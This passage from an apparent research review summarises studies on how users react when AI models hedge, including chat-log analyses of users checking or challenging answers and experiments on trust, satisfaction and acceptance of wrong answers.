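Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people respond to hedges outside the laboratory. They analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of chats. About three quarters of the pairs contained a claim that the user could accept, check by asking for evidence or confirmation, or challenge. A language model sorted the users' messages into these categories. Users checked or challenged claims 28.7% of the time.

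Users were slightly more likely to check or challenge answers with uncertain wording. After adjustment for topic, length, model and position in the conversation, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high as for other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. For example, if answers without a hedge drew 10 checks per 100 acceptances, hedged answers would draw about 11. For answers that suggested checking the evidence or seeking confirmation, the corresponding figures were 1.23 and 1.24. Telling users to verify something may therefore prompt more scrutiny than sounding unsure about it.

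These effects look much smaller than those in the experiments. Regular users may have stopped paying attention to hedges, but it is also possible that many hedges in real answers concerned minor points, or that users checked hedged answers in a search engine without mentioning it. Biswas and Lin could observe only what people typed next and had no measure of whether the answers were right, so they couldn't tell whether the extra checking was appropriate. Other differences between hedged and unhedged answers could also explain such a small association.

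### Whether sounding humble raises trust

The opposite worry is that hedging makes a model seem honest, so people trust it more than they should. The evidence for this is thin. The clearest positive result comes from Xu, Song and Lee (2025), who had 156 people play the word game Codenames with simulated language-model advice. As Rathi and colleagues note, players trusted the advice most when it expressed medium uncertainty. They were also more satisfied and performed better than with high or low uncertainty. This pattern held regardless of how accurate the advice was, so total trust rose for reasons other than the advice's quality. Since the players also did better, their reliance may have become more appropriate, or at least no worse.

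Other experiments don't show the same benefit. In the study of medical questions, people's willingness to use the system again fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when it used first-person hedges. With impersonal hedges it was 3.36, too close to the control group to count as a rise. Neither kind of hedge changed how competent, honest or human people thought the system was. Park and colleagues found no increase in trust from a hedged tone either. People preferred MetaFaith's well-phrased hedges to clumsier ones, but preferring one hedged answer to another doesn't show greater trust.

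Asked why the system expressed uncertainty, most participants in the medical study said that it had not found a clear answer. A few were suspicious. One suggested that it did so "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful", and another that it wanted to escape responsibility for mistakes.

If a model often admits doubt, readers may take the absence of a hedge as a guarantee and accept its unhedged errors more readily. This extra trust is justified only if the model hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

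Two of the experiments allow a rough check of whether hedging some answers makes people trust unhedged wrong answers more. On the medical questions, people accepted 67.0% of wrong answers in the control group, 67.2% of unhedged wrong answers in the group with impersonal hedges, and 56.4% in the group with first-person hedges. In the puzzle task, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37% when the hedges were perfectly placed, and rose from 56% to 62% when they were based on the model's own uncertainty. Only the last result suggests misplaced trust, and the rise is small. Neither study was designed to test this effect, and both were single sessions, so people had little time to form expectations about when the AI would hedge.
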